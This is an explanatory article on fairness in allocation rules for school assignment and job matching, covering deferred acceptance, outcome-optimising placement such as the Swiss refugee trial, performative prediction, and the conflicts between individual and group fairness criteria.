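# Fairness in school assignment and job matching when the allocation rule shapes who applies

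## How does an allocation system work, and how can its rule change who applies?

School assignment and job matching are both allocation problems, in which a school district, employer or public agency has a limited number of places and more people want some of them than can have them. Many organisations now leave much of the decision about who gets which place to an allocation rule, a published or coded procedure that uses information about people and places to produce an assignment. Economists and computer scientists judge these rules on efficiency, meaning how much good the places do, and on fairness, both to individual applicants and to groups such as racial minorities or low-income families.

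Most of the theory comes from two research fields, mechanism design and machine learning. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules for people who have preferences and act on them. Machine learning supplies predictions, such as who will do well at a school or in a job. In *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness*, Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021) argue that machine learning traditionally treats people as data points without agency, so its definitions of fairness tend to ignore preferences and strategic behaviour. They also argue that mechanism design often takes preferences as known and tends to miss systematic discrimination. Ignoring preferences and strategic behaviour is a problem here because people react to allocation rules. They apply or stay away, study harder, move house or leave for a private school, so any fairness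 statistic computed on the applicants describes a group that the rule helped to select.

### Matching on preferences and priorities

In one common kind of system, applicants rank the places they want, and each school or employer has a priority order for accepting applicants. Law or district policy usually sets a public school's priority order. A child may move up if a sibling already attends or the family lives within walking distance, and a lottery breaks ties.

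An algorithm then combines the rankings with the priorities. A widely used one is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Applicants propose to schools down their lists, and each school provisionally holds its highest-priority proposers, up to its capacity, until the algorithm has no more rejections to make. Take three students and three schools with one seat each:

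| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1's list | b | a | c |
| Student 2's list | a | b | c |
| Student 3's list | a | b | c |
| School a's priority | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| School b's priority | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| School c's priority | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Student 1 proposes to b, and students 2 and 3 both propose to a. School a has student 3 above student 2, so it holds 3 and rejects 2. School b holds 1.
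2. Student 2 proposes to b, where 2 has priority over 1. School b holds 2 and rejects 1.
3. Student 1 proposes to a, where 1 has top priority. School a holds 1 and rejects 3.
4. Student 3 proposes to b, which keeps student 2.
5. Student 3 proposes to c, which has an empty seat. Every student now has a place, and the provisional places become final: 1 at a, 2 at b, 3 at c.

Acceptance is "deferred" in the sense that student 3 held the seat at a for two rounds and then lost it. The result contains no justified envy, which would mean an applicant preferring a place held by someone with lower priority for it. Student 3 would rather be at a or b, but the students there both have higher priority. (Students 1 and 2 would each rather have the other's seat, which is an efficiency loss.)

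Deferred acceptance also gives students no reason to misreport their preferences, as long as they can list every school they want. Other rules do give them a reason, including the one Boston's school district used around 2000. Under that rule, each school first filled its seats from the applicants who had listed it first, and every acceptance was immediately final. With the same three students, 1 would get b and 3 would get a in the first round. Student 2, who has top priority at b, would end up at c, but would have secured b by listing it first. Families who understood the Boston rule therefore had good reason to hide their real first choice.

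*Who Gets What in Education* (Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Walters, 2026) describes New York City's high school match, in which about 80,000 eighth graders a year rank programmes at roughly 400 schools. In the period studied, about 82 percent of applicants got a place in the main round and 8 percent in a supplementary round, and the district placed the remaining 10 percent itself. Some programmes rank applicants on grades or auditions, while others use random numbers within each priority group. New York City Public Schools' *The Match* advises families to list programmes in their true order of preference, because no other strategy does better.

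That advice was less reliable when lists were short. The city capped high school lists at 12 choices until 2024, when it began to allow an unlimited number (CBS News, 2024). Under a cap, a family has some reason to use a slot on a less preferred school that is likely to admit the child. Because a cap can change the lists that researchers read as preferences, Park and Hahm (2023), in *Location Choice, Commuting, and School Choice*, studied the city's middle school applications from 2014–15, a year without a cap.

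### Assignment by predicted outcome

In other systems, the agency picks an outcome, such as employment or test scores, and predicts it for every person in every possible place. It then looks for the optimal allocation, which is the assignment with the highest predicted total that fits within capacity.

The second step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and the limits are all simple weighted sums. Write p<sub>ij</sub> for the predicted outcome of person i in place j, and let x<sub>ij</sub> equal 1 if person i goes to place j and 0 if not. The program chooses the x<sub>ij</sub> to

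maximise Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>ij</sub>

subject to Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>ij</sub> = 1 for each person (everyone goes somewhere) and Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>ij</sub> ≤ c<sub>j</sub> for each place, where c<sub>j</sub> is its capacity.

Maximizing the expected number of jobs can mean sending someone to a town where they are less likely to find work. Suppose towns X and Y have room for one person each. Person A has a 60 percent chance of finding work in X and 50 percent in Y. Person B has a 55 percent chance in X and 20 percent in Y. Sending A to X and B to Y gives an expected 0.80 jobs, while the reverse gives 1.05. The program therefore sends A to Y, where A's chances are lower, without taking into account where either person wants to live.

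Switzerland has used a system of this type to place refugees among its 26 cantons, as described in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026). A statistical model for each canton uses a few facts, such as age, nationality and native language, to predict the share of the first three years that a refugee will spend in work. An optimisation step then recommends a canton for each case (usually a family or a single person). The recommendations are subject to quotas that spread refugees overall, and several nationalities separately, roughly in proportion to cantonal population. Because cases arrive one at a time, the program also has to keep slots free for later arrivals. Placement officers can override the recommendation, though they followed it 97 percent of the time. Refugees' own preferences do not count, apart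 from narrow legal exceptions such as close family ties or health needs.

The trial covered 2,000 cases placed between 2020 and 2023. Half received the optimised recommendation and half a random one under identical quotas. The comparison group spent 22.3 percent of its first three years in work. The optimised group spent 2.2 percentage points more, a gain of about 10 percent, though the 95 percent confidence interval (0.05 to 4.33 points) only just excludes zero. The difference grew with time, and after 36 months the share of cases with an adult in work was 5.2 percentage points higher in the optimised group.

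Earlier tests of such systems on old placement records produced much larger estimates, with gains of 40 to 75 percent in predicted employment. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which reports these results, warns that such figures can be inflated. An optimiser picks the placements with the highest predictions, and some predictions are high only because the model overestimated. Predicted gains are clearly a poor substitute for measured ones, but the Swiss trial doesn't show how much of the gap this error explains, because it ran during the pandemic, under tight quotas, and on half of the caseload.

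Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues calculated what would happen if New York assigned students to schools to maximise achievement, which it does not currently do. With school capacities fixed, average maths scores would rise by 0.09σ, where σ is one standard deviation of test scores. The calculation assumes that each school's effect on its students stays the same whatever mix of students it receives, and that the list of students does not change. The second assumption is hard to believe, because about 77 percent of students would attend school outside their home borough, at an average distance of 9.4 miles. The economists expect strong resistance, and point out that court-ordered busing led to a backlash and drove families out of school districts.

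### From eligible population to enrolment

The eligible population is everyone who could apply and would meet the entry conditions. The applicant pool is the part of that population that applies. Applicants submit a ranked list or, for many jobs, a single application. Some of them receive an offer, and they either enrol or turn it down. A response is any change in behaviour that the allocation rule causes, and some responses begin years before the application is due.

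An allocation rule can change how people prepare before they apply. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, studied a US Supreme Court ruling that reinstated race-conscious university admissions in three states. In Texas, racial gaps in school grades, attendance and college applications narrowed afterwards. The improvements for minority students were concentrated in the top half of the test-score distribution, where the policy had most increased the reward for extra work. The rule therefore changed both who was qualified and who applied.

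Moving is another early response. In New York, a family's home district largely determines which middle schools a child can apply to and the child's chance of admission. Park and Hahm compared neighbouring census blocks on opposite sides of district boundaries. Blocks in a district whose schools scored one standard deviation higher held 22 percent more households with a child applying to middle school. Some students switch schools instead. Texas guarantees places at its public universities to students in the top tenth of their high school class, which makes a less competitive high school more attractive. Cullen, Long and Reback (2011) found in *Jockeying for Position* that as many as 25 percent of students with both a motive and an opportunity to switch enrolled in a different high school to improve their chances. Those who switched typically displaced minority students from the top tenth.

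At the later stages, families can rank schools differently or leave. *Integrating New York City Schools* (Idoux, 2022) examined two local reforms of selective middle school admissions. Segregation fell, but families also changed their applications, and more white and high-income students left the public system.

These responses interact, so their combined effect is hard to guess. Park and Hahm built a model in which families first choose a home, then apply, then either enrol or opt out. They used it to simulate admission purely by lottery in District 2, which covers lower and mid-Manhattan and has the city's highest test scores. With every family's home held fixed, the lottery cut the test-score gap between the schools minority students attend and those other students attend by 7 percent. When families could move, about half of that effect disappeared. Some minority families moved closer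 to District 2, which helped narrow the gap, but most of the non-minority families living there left for districts where an address still secured a good school. The lottery also drew more applications, which lowered everyone's chances of admission, so fewer minority families moved closer and more non-minority families left. These moves are simulated, but the model is based on the observed behaviour of families at the boundaries.

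### A population that depends on the rule

Computer scientists call a rule or prediction performative when it tends to change the population it was designed for. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. New York now tells high school applicants whether their chance of an offer from each programme is high, medium or low. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if many students apply to a programme because their chance there is high, the chance falls.

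Conventional analysis assumes one fixed population D, but Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model in use. For an allocation rule f, the applicant population becomes D(f), which describes how many people apply, which groups they come from, their qualifications and their ranked lists. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, use similar notation for an employer whose hiring policy affects how much workers invest in their skills. In their example, D(f) is a long-run population, reached as older workers retire and new ones train knowing the policy. They assume that each group's share of the population stays the same under every policy. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves out a change that matters for schools and employers, where a rule can attract one group and deter another.

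When the rule affects who applies, "the best rule" can mean two things. In an invented example, an agency has 100 places on a training course and wants as many trainees as possible to find work. It currently selects by interview, and 200 people apply, half of whom have a certificate. After the course, 70 percent of applicants with a certificate would find work, compared with 50 percent of those without. The agency is considering replacing the interview with either a rule that admits only certificate-holders or a lottery. With today's applicants, 70 trainees would find work under the certificate rule and 60 on average under the lottery.

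The example changes if people respond to the rule. Under the certificate rule, 50 of those without a certificate buy one on a weekend course that does nothing for their job prospects, and the other 50 do not apply. That leaves 150 applicants with certificates, of whom 95 would find work, so filling 100 places at random leads to about 63 people finding work. Under the lottery, another 100 people apply who could never take a day off for an interview. None has a certificate, but 75 percent of them would find work. The pool of 300 then contains 195 people who would find work, so filling 100 places at random leads to 65 people finding work.

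| Successes from 100 places | Today's applicants | Applicants under the certificate rule | Applicants under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate rule | 70 | 63 | 70 |
| Lottery | 60 | 63 | 65 |

The certificate rule is best for today's applicants, but the lottery is best once we account for how each rule changes who applies. If V(f, D) is the value of rule f on population D, D(f) is the population that applies under f, and f<sub>0</sub> is the current rule, then the certificate rule maximises V(f, D(f<sub>0</sub>)) and the lottery maximises V(f, D(f)).

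The last two columns show why updating the rule with fresh data may not help. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the usual practice as a loop of optimising the model, deploying it, watching the population shift, and repeating. Once the agency has adopted the certificate rule, its new data show 63 successes under either rule, so it has no reason to change. If it had adopted the lottery, it would conclude from its data that certificates could raise the total from 65 to 70, but switching would lower it to 63. Perdomo and colleagues call a rule "performatively stable" if it is the best choice for the population it produces, and "performatively optimal" if no other rule would do better when each is judged on the population it produces. Here the certificate rule is stable and the lottery is optimal. They prove that repeated retraining settles close to the optimum under certain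 conditions, chiefly that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the population. Admission rules with sharp cutoffs and few seats may not meet these conditions.

When places are limited, one applicant's effort changes another's chances, which creates a further feedback loop. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) models a college that scores applicants on grades and tests and admits a fixed share of them. Students see last year's cutoff, and some pay for tutoring to get over it. Scores rise, so the college must raise the cutoff to stay within capacity, and next year's students react to the new one. Under suitable conditions the cutoff stabilizes, and Sahoo and Wager judge each scoring rule by the results at that point. A rule that produces a high cutoff is not necessarily good for the college, because students differ in both their starting scores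 and their ability to raise them.

The same reversal can affect the trade-off between fairness and performance. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) considers policies that give different weights to fairness, each an efficient compromise for the population before deployment. After people respond, one of these policies can be worse than another on performance, fairness or both, and the fairer policy is sometimes also better for the decision-maker.

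This matters more when people can react to the rule. In the Swiss trial, refugees had little room to react because they did not know how their canton had been chosen and the law restricted moves between cantons. Only 5.4 percent of cases in the comparison group moved within three years. The system performed worse for people placed in 2020 and 2021, probably because of the pandemic's effect on the labour market, a shift in the population that the rule did not cause. Families choosing schools have far more room to react, and a district considering a new rule has records only from D(f<sub>0</sub>), the applicants that its old rule produced.

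## What counts as fair treatment of one applicant, and of a group?

Most definitions of fairness start from a fixed list of applicants. Individual fairness requires that applicants who are alike in the relevant respects be treated alike. Group fairness requires that a chosen statistic, such as the admission rate, be equal across groups. A rule can meet one requirement and fail the other, and some group requirements conflict with each other.

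### Priorities and ties

When schools rank applicants by priority, economists usually check for justified envy, which occurs when an applicant prefers someone else's place to their own and has higher priority for it. They call an assignment stable if it has no justified envy, leaves no wanted seat empty, and sends nobody to a school they would rather refuse. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable assignment.

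This test assumes that a school can put any two students in order, but many children have the same priority, so a lottery must decide between them. Equal treatment usually means that people with equal claims get equal chances, and some lotteries achieve this better than others. Suppose three applicants qualify only for jobs X and Y, while a fourth qualifies for X, Y and Z. If the agency draws names and lets each person choose, the fourth applicant may take X, which leaves one job for the other three. If it gives Z to the fourth applicant and draws two of the others for X and Y, those three each have a two-in-three chance of a job. *Fair-by-design matching* (2018) gives an algorithm that finds the lottery with the strongest possible guarantee for every applicant, and proves that this lottery fills as many places as any other method. However, the algorithm counts any place as a success, even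 if the fourth applicant wanted X and got Z.

Karni, Rothblum and Yona (2021) prove in *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings* that random tie-breaking inside deferred acceptance can treat equally qualified people very differently, even when every institution is indifferent between them. In a small invented example, students P and Q are equally qualified, so every school ranks them together and breaks the tie at random. Student R has different strengths, which school a values more and school b values less.

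| | Order |
|---|---|
| P's list | a, b, c |
| Q's list | a, c, b |
| R's list | b, a, c |
| School a's priority | R, then P and Q tied |
| School b's priority | P and Q tied, then R |

P and Q both apply to a, and R applies to b. If P wins the tie at a, Q moves on to c and the algorithm stops. If Q wins, P moves on to b and displaces R, who then applies to a and displaces Q. Q therefore ends up at c either way, while P is equally likely to get a or b. Neither outcome contains justified envy, but only P has any chance of going to a, even though both students rank it first and are equally qualified.

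Karni and colleagues designed algorithms that are both stable and fair in this sense. They work when applicants fall into clear classes of equals and every institution is completely indifferent within each class. If either condition fails, no algorithm in a broad family that includes deferred acceptance can guarantee both stability and fairness.

### Similar people, similar chances

Clear classes of equals are rare. One exam mark may separate two applicants, and a cutoff between them gives one a place and the other nothing. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, use a measure of similarity instead of a ranking. The distance d(x, y) is 0 for two people who are the same for the purpose at hand and 1 for two who are entirely different. An allocation rule M gives each person x a set of chances M(x), and it is fair if

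D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y,

where D is the distance between two sets of chances. For a yes-or-no decision, D is simply the difference in the chance of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of admission, the other must have between 60 and 80 percent. A rule that gives everyone the same chances always passes this test. The decision-maker then picks the most useful of all the rules that pass, which is another linear program.

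A rule that treats similar applicants similarly usually has to involve some chance. Devic, Kempe and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty*. Suppose applicants are lined up from one who clearly should get a place to one who clearly should not, with each person similar to the next. If every decision is a definite yes or no, the answer must switch somewhere along the line, and the rule then treats two similar people completely differently. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions seldom use explicit lotteries for high-stakes decisions, possibly because people suspect that the lotteries are rigged. School lotteries are an exception.

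Choosing d is the difficult part. Two applicants may have the same exam mark although one attended a much poorer school. Some people would call them equal, and others would say that the applicant from the poorer school has shown more ability. Dwork and colleagues describe finding and justifying the measure as one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. A public measure is better than a hidden one because people can argue about it, but whoever sets it still decides much of the outcome.

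Treating similar people similarly can also be bad for all of them. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes a university that assigns interview slots at a careers fair to three equally qualified candidates, each with a different favourite among three employers. Dwork and colleagues' requirement gives all three the same chances, such as one in three for each employer, even though the university could give everyone their favourite. An alternative requirement, envy-freeness, means that nobody prefers another person's outcome to their own. It lets the university give all three their favourites, but it is too strict in other cases. If a much weaker candidate wants the same interview as one of the three, the university can't give it to the stronger candidate without causing envy.

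Kim and colleagues propose a compromise that they call preference-informed individual fairness, which allows unequal treatment when the person concerned likes it at least as much. Write π(i) for the chances that candidate i receives. For every pair i and j, there must be an alternative set of chances p such that

- p is close enough to what j received, so D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and
- i likes π(i) at least as much as p.

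The allocation at the careers fair passes because similar treatment would have meant giving the first candidate something like the second candidate's interview, which the first candidate likes less. The weak candidate is far from the others under d, so the rule requires no particular treatment for them. Kim and colleagues show that the best total satisfaction under this definition can exceed the best under the original one by a factor that grows with the number of people.

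Devic and colleagues object that the new definition permits good outcomes but doesn't require them. Suppose two equally qualified people apply for two jobs and each wants a different one. An agency that assigns the jobs by coin toss satisfies the definition, because both applicants have the same chances, but half the time each gets the job the other wanted.

### When merit is uncertain

Devic and colleagues prefer to treat qualifications as a claim on a good outcome. If an institution knew everyone's merit exactly, they argue, nobody should prefer a place held by someone with less merit to their own. This is the absence of justified envy, with merit as the priority order. Grades and interviews reveal merit only imperfectly, and Devic and colleagues hold that nobody should do worse because of the institution's uncertainty.

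The method has four steps.

1. Use the available data to estimate how likely each possible combination of merits is.
2. Draw one combination at random, treat it as the truth, and run deferred acceptance.
3. Repeat this many times and record how often each person x gets one of their top k choices. Call this share ℓ<sub>x,k</sub>.
4. Choose a rule that gives each person at least that chance of a top-k choice, for every k.

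Suppose two people want one job and, given the evidence, there is a 60 percent chance that the first would be better at it. Always hiring the first person is unfair under this definition, because the second has a 40 percent chance of deserving the job and is therefore entitled to a 40 percent chance of getting it. A weaker version guarantees only a fraction φ of each entitlement. With φ = 0.5, the guarantees fall to 30 and 20 percent, and the employer could give the first person a chance as high as 80 percent.

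Somebody still has to define merit. For a job, it could mean being ready on the first day, or performing well after one year or five. Devic and colleagues leave this to experts in the field, who also have to judge what can be inferred from the data. If those experts underestimate one group, a rule that is perfectly fair by their estimates will undervalue that group too.

### Biased scores and disputed priorities

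In *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, Kumar and Vishnoi (2025) calculate how much harm a biased evaluation can do. In their model, two groups have the same true abilities, but evaluators multiply the disadvantaged group's scores by a number β below 1. Everyone prefers the first of two institutions, which judges candidates on one attribute. The second may use the same attribute, a different one, or a mixture.

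If two groups are the same size, β = 0.8 (a one-fifth markdown of the disadvantaged group's scores), and each institution can admit a quarter of all candidates, then under Kumar and Vishnoi's equations the cutoff at the first institution, which everyone wants, is two-thirds of the maximum score. That institution admits 33 percent of the advantaged group and 17 percent of the disadvantaged group, so the markdown makes disadvantaged candidates half as likely as advantaged ones to get in.

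The overall result depends on which attribute the second institution uses. If it uses the same attribute as the first, 56 percent of the advantaged group and 44 percent of the disadvantaged group get a place somewhere, a ratio of 0.80. If it uses an unrelated attribute, the figures are 61 and 39 percent, a ratio of 0.64. With unrelated attributes, candidates have two separate chances to score well, so the second institution's cutoff rises, and a proportional markdown does more harm at a higher cutoff. Yet neither assignment contains justified envy if the biased scores define the priorities.

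Some admissions systems try to correct for disadvantage by adjusting the priority order. Chinese colleges, for example, add points to minority students' entrance exam scores. Such adjustments can hurt the students they are meant to help. *School Choice Problems with Priority Adjustments* (Kitahara and Okumura, 2026) gives an example with four students and four schools with one seat each. School b raises students 2 and 3 above student 1, and school c raises student 2 above student 3.

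| | Original order | Adjusted order |
|---|---|---|
| School a | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| School b | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| School c | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| School d | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Student 1 ranks the schools b, a, c, d. Student 2 ranks them a, c, b, d. Students 3 and 4 both rank them a, b, c, d.

Under the original order, deferred acceptance gives students 1 and 2 their first choices, b and a. Student 4 gets c and student 3 gets d. Under the adjusted order, student 3 displaces student 1 at b, and student 1 then displaces student 2 at a. School c turns student 2 down, and student 2 then displaces student 3 at b, so student 3 still ends up at d. The adjustment moves student 1 from their first choice to their second and student 2 from their first to their third, and nobody gains.

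Kitahara and Okumura propose that a priority claim should bind only when both the original and the adjusted order support it. Student 3's claim to b over student 1 appears only in the adjusted order, so the school may set it aside and both first choices can stand. To find such assignments, they modify deferred acceptance so that it fixes the places of students who can't do any better and then runs again without them, while protecting any claim that both orders support. They prove that no other assignment respecting those claims would help one of the favoured students without hurting another. A stronger adjustment also never hurts some favoured students without helping any others. The economist Fuhito Kojima had already shown that no mechanism can offer this second guarantee if it always respects the adjusted order in full.

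The proposal makes sense if both orders are legitimate, for instance when one reflects exam marks and the other a diversity goal. It is harder to defend if the adjustment corrects a known bias, because Student 3's claim would then be valid and the school would be disregarding it based on scores it had found to be wrong.

### Equal rates for groups

Group fairness compares rates instead of individuals. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 60 seats, and 60 of the applicants from A and 30 from B are qualified. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who are qualified, so the base rates are 60 and 30 percent. For now, assume the school knows exactly who is qualified and admits only those applicants.

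Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups, so the school would admit 30 people from each. Equalised odds means equal selection rates across groups both among the qualified and among the unqualified. The school would then admit 40 people from A and 20 from B, two-thirds of the qualified applicants in each group.

| | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Seats for A and B | 30 and 30 | 40 and 20 |
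| Selection rate in A and B | 30% and 30% | 40% and 20% |
| Chance of a seat if qualified, A and B | 50% and 100% | 67% and 67% |

Predictive parity means that the same share of those selected from each group is qualified. Both allocations satisfy it because everyone the school admits is qualified.

US employment law has a looser version of demographic parity. Under the four-fifths rule, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes, it counts as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the rate for the group selected most often. The 40–20 split fails because B's rate is half of A's, while a 33–27 split would pass.

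Anyone can check demographic parity from a list of applicants and offers. Equalised odds also requires a reliable record of who was really qualified, as Bargh (2026) points out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. Schools and employers rarely have one, because they don't see how the people they rejected would have done. The base rates may also come from biased records. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites research in which resampling hiring data to equalise the base rates seemed to produce parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10 percent.

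However, demographic parity does not restrict who gets the seats within each group. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an organisation that deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority so that it can later cite their poor results to justify discrimination. In the example above, the school could fill all 30 of B's seats with unqualified applicants and still report equal rates.

In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues use a requirement related to equalised odds that applies only to qualified people. In one of their examples, a company advertises programming jobs on social media, and fairness means that a programmer's chance of seeing the advertisement does not depend on their demographic group. The practical effect of this requirement depends on how well the company can find the programmers. Similarly, the fair split of the 60 seats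 depends on whether the school can identify qualified applicants. If it can, equal chances for them mean 40 seats for A and 20 for B. If it can only draw names at random within each group, equal chances mean 30 seats for each.

Equal rates are also not well suited to hiring software that returns a ranked shortlist instead of a yes or no. Recruiters pay most attention to the names at the top, so two groups can have equal numbers on the list but very different prospects. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) therefore discusses measures that compare how much exposure candidates get from their positions.

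### Why the group criteria conflict

Real selection tests make mistakes. Suppose the school's test passes 80 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified applicants in every group. This test satisfies equalised odds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 |
| All who pass | 56 | 38 |
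| Share of those passing who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

The test makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but a pass is weaker evidence that someone is qualified if they are in B. More of B's applicants are unqualified, so more of them pass by mistake. In total, 94 people pass and there are only 60 seats, but a lottery among them would leave the expected percentages in the last row roughly unchanged.

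The same thing happens with any test of this kind. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of its qualified applicants who pass, and f the share of its unqualified applicants who pass. If v is the share of those passing who are qualified, then

v / (1 − v) = p / (1 − p) × t / f.

For A, the right-hand side is 60/40 × 80/20 = 6, so v is 6/7, or 86 percent. For B, it is 30/70 × 80/20 = 1.71, so v is 63 percent. If t and f are the same in both groups and p is not, v has to differ, so equalised odds and predictive parity are incompatible here. This equation is a rearrangement of one in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

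Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for probability scores. They consider three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, say 0.7, the same share of each group (70 percent) turns out to be qualified.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

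A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. It can come close only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates were so far apart, both sides could be right about the numbers.

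Chouldechova's version of the theorem has an extra exception for a test that never passes an unqualified person. In that case f is zero and v is 100 percent in both groups, even if the test misses many qualified people. Kleinberg and colleagues' version does not allow this exception, because its conditions also apply to people with low scores. Suppose the school's test passed 80 percent of the qualified applicants and none of the unqualified. Of those who failed, 12 of 52 in A would be qualified (23 percent), compared with 6 of 76 in B (8 percent). An applicant who failed would then be more likely to be qualified if they came from A, which matters if the school offers second interviews.

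A school can choose which criterion to give up. A stricter cutoff for B might pass 70 percent of its qualified applicants and 5 percent of its unqualified ones, which would make a pass equally reliable in both groups. But qualified applicants from B would have a 70 percent chance of passing, compared with 80 percent for those from A. Bargh analyses a further conflict, which arises from demographic parity. A group's overall pass rate is f + p(t − f), so if t and f are the same in both groups and the base rates differ, the pass rates can be equal only when t = f. Such a test would be useless for selection because it would pass qualified and unqualified applicants equally often. Bargh recommends examining the base rates before enforcing demographic parity.

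*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria, however long, can certify that a model is fair. Approximate fairness remains possible, but the further apart the base rates are, the more fairness a designer has to give up to keep the same predictive power. These calculations all use applicants' base rates, which may differ from those of the eligible population. The original theorems also assume that base rates are fixed, but *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption.

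### When individual and group fairness agree

Whether fairness to individuals produces equal selection rates for groups depends on how different the groups are. Dwork and colleagues measure that difference with the earthmover distance, the smallest average distance one group's members would have to move for their group to look like the other. They prove that this distance is the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair rule can produce.

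In the example with 60 seats, suppose the distance between two applicants is 0 if both are qualified or both are unqualified, and 1 otherwise. Group B would match group A if 30 of its 100 members moved from unqualified to qualified, so the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.3. Selection rates can therefore differ by up to 30 percentage points without violating individual fairness. The 40–20 split has a gap of 20 points, and with 90 seats the gap would reach 30. If both groups had the same share of qualified applicants, the distance would be zero and individual fairness would guarantee demographic parity. A lottery open to everyone satisfies both criteria whatever share of each group is qualified, but it ignores qualifications.

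Group and individual fairness usually conflict unless base rates are equal or the school uses a lottery. Under the 30–30 split, a qualified applicant from A is half as likely to get a seat as an equally qualified applicant from B. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) argues that the two kinds of fairness can be complementary, since group fairness concerns attributes that should be irrelevant and individual fairness concerns attributes that should matter. This is a reasonable description of their aims, but it doesn't tell a school how to allocate these 60 seats.

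*Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) links the choice between individual and group fairness to two beliefs about the data. One is that scores reflect people's real abilities, which favours treating people with equal scores equally. The other is that the groups are really equal, so any difference in their scores comes from discrimination or faulty measurement, which favours demographic parity. The paper's algorithm has a setting, θ, that runs from 0, where everyone keeps their original score, to 1, where every group has the same distribution of scores. Changing θ doesn't reorder people within a group. A school could raise θ just far enough to comply with the four-fifths rule.

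Nobody can observe true ability, so the data can't show which belief is right. A high θ can harm a disadvantaged group that happens to score unusually well, because the algorithm pulls its scores down towards the common distribution.

Dwork and colleagues suggest a different compromise for a school that wants parity even though the groups differ. The school matches members of B with counterparts in A, keeping the distances as small as possible, and gives each member of B the same chance of a seat as their counterpart. Suppose 30 of the 60 seats go to A, so that qualified applicants from A each have a 50 percent chance. The 30 qualified applicants from B are matched with qualified counterparts, so they also have a 50 percent chance and win 15 seats. The 70 unqualified applicants from B share the remaining 30 qualified counterparts and win the other 15 seats. Qualified people have equal chances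 in both groups, but a quarter of all the seats go to unqualified people. The simple 30–30 split gives no seats to unqualified people, but it favours qualified applicants from B over those from A.

### Reserves, and the order of filling seats

School systems often pursue group fairness through quotas and reserves, which *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes as the common ways to add affirmative action to deferred acceptance. A maximum quota caps the number of students from a group. A reserve sets aside seats for members of a named group, and anyone can compete for the remaining seats.

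Reserving seats for particular groups requires changing the definition of justified envy. Under the definition in *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025), higher priority does not entitle a student to a reserved seat held by someone from another group. A student can still object if a reserved seat goes to a lower-priority member of their own group.

The effect of a reserve depends heavily on which seats the school fills first. Suppose a school has ten seats, reserves four for group B, and ranks applicants by exam score. Group B's applicants rank 2nd, 5th, 9th, 12th, 14th and 15th, and everyone else in the top 15 belongs to group A.

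| | Ranks admitted from B | Ranks admitted from A |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 2, 5, 9 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 |
| Reserved seats first | 2, 5, 9, 12 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Open seats first | 2, 5, 9, 12, 14, 15 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |

If the school fills the reserved seats first, they go to B's four best applicants, three of whom would have got in anyway, so the reserve adds only one student from B. If the school fills the open seats first, the students ranked 2nd and 5th take open seats, leaving all four reserved seats for others in B, and the reserve adds three students. A reserve of six seats, filled first, would produce the same result, so the number of reserved seats means little unless the school also publishes the order in which it fills seats.

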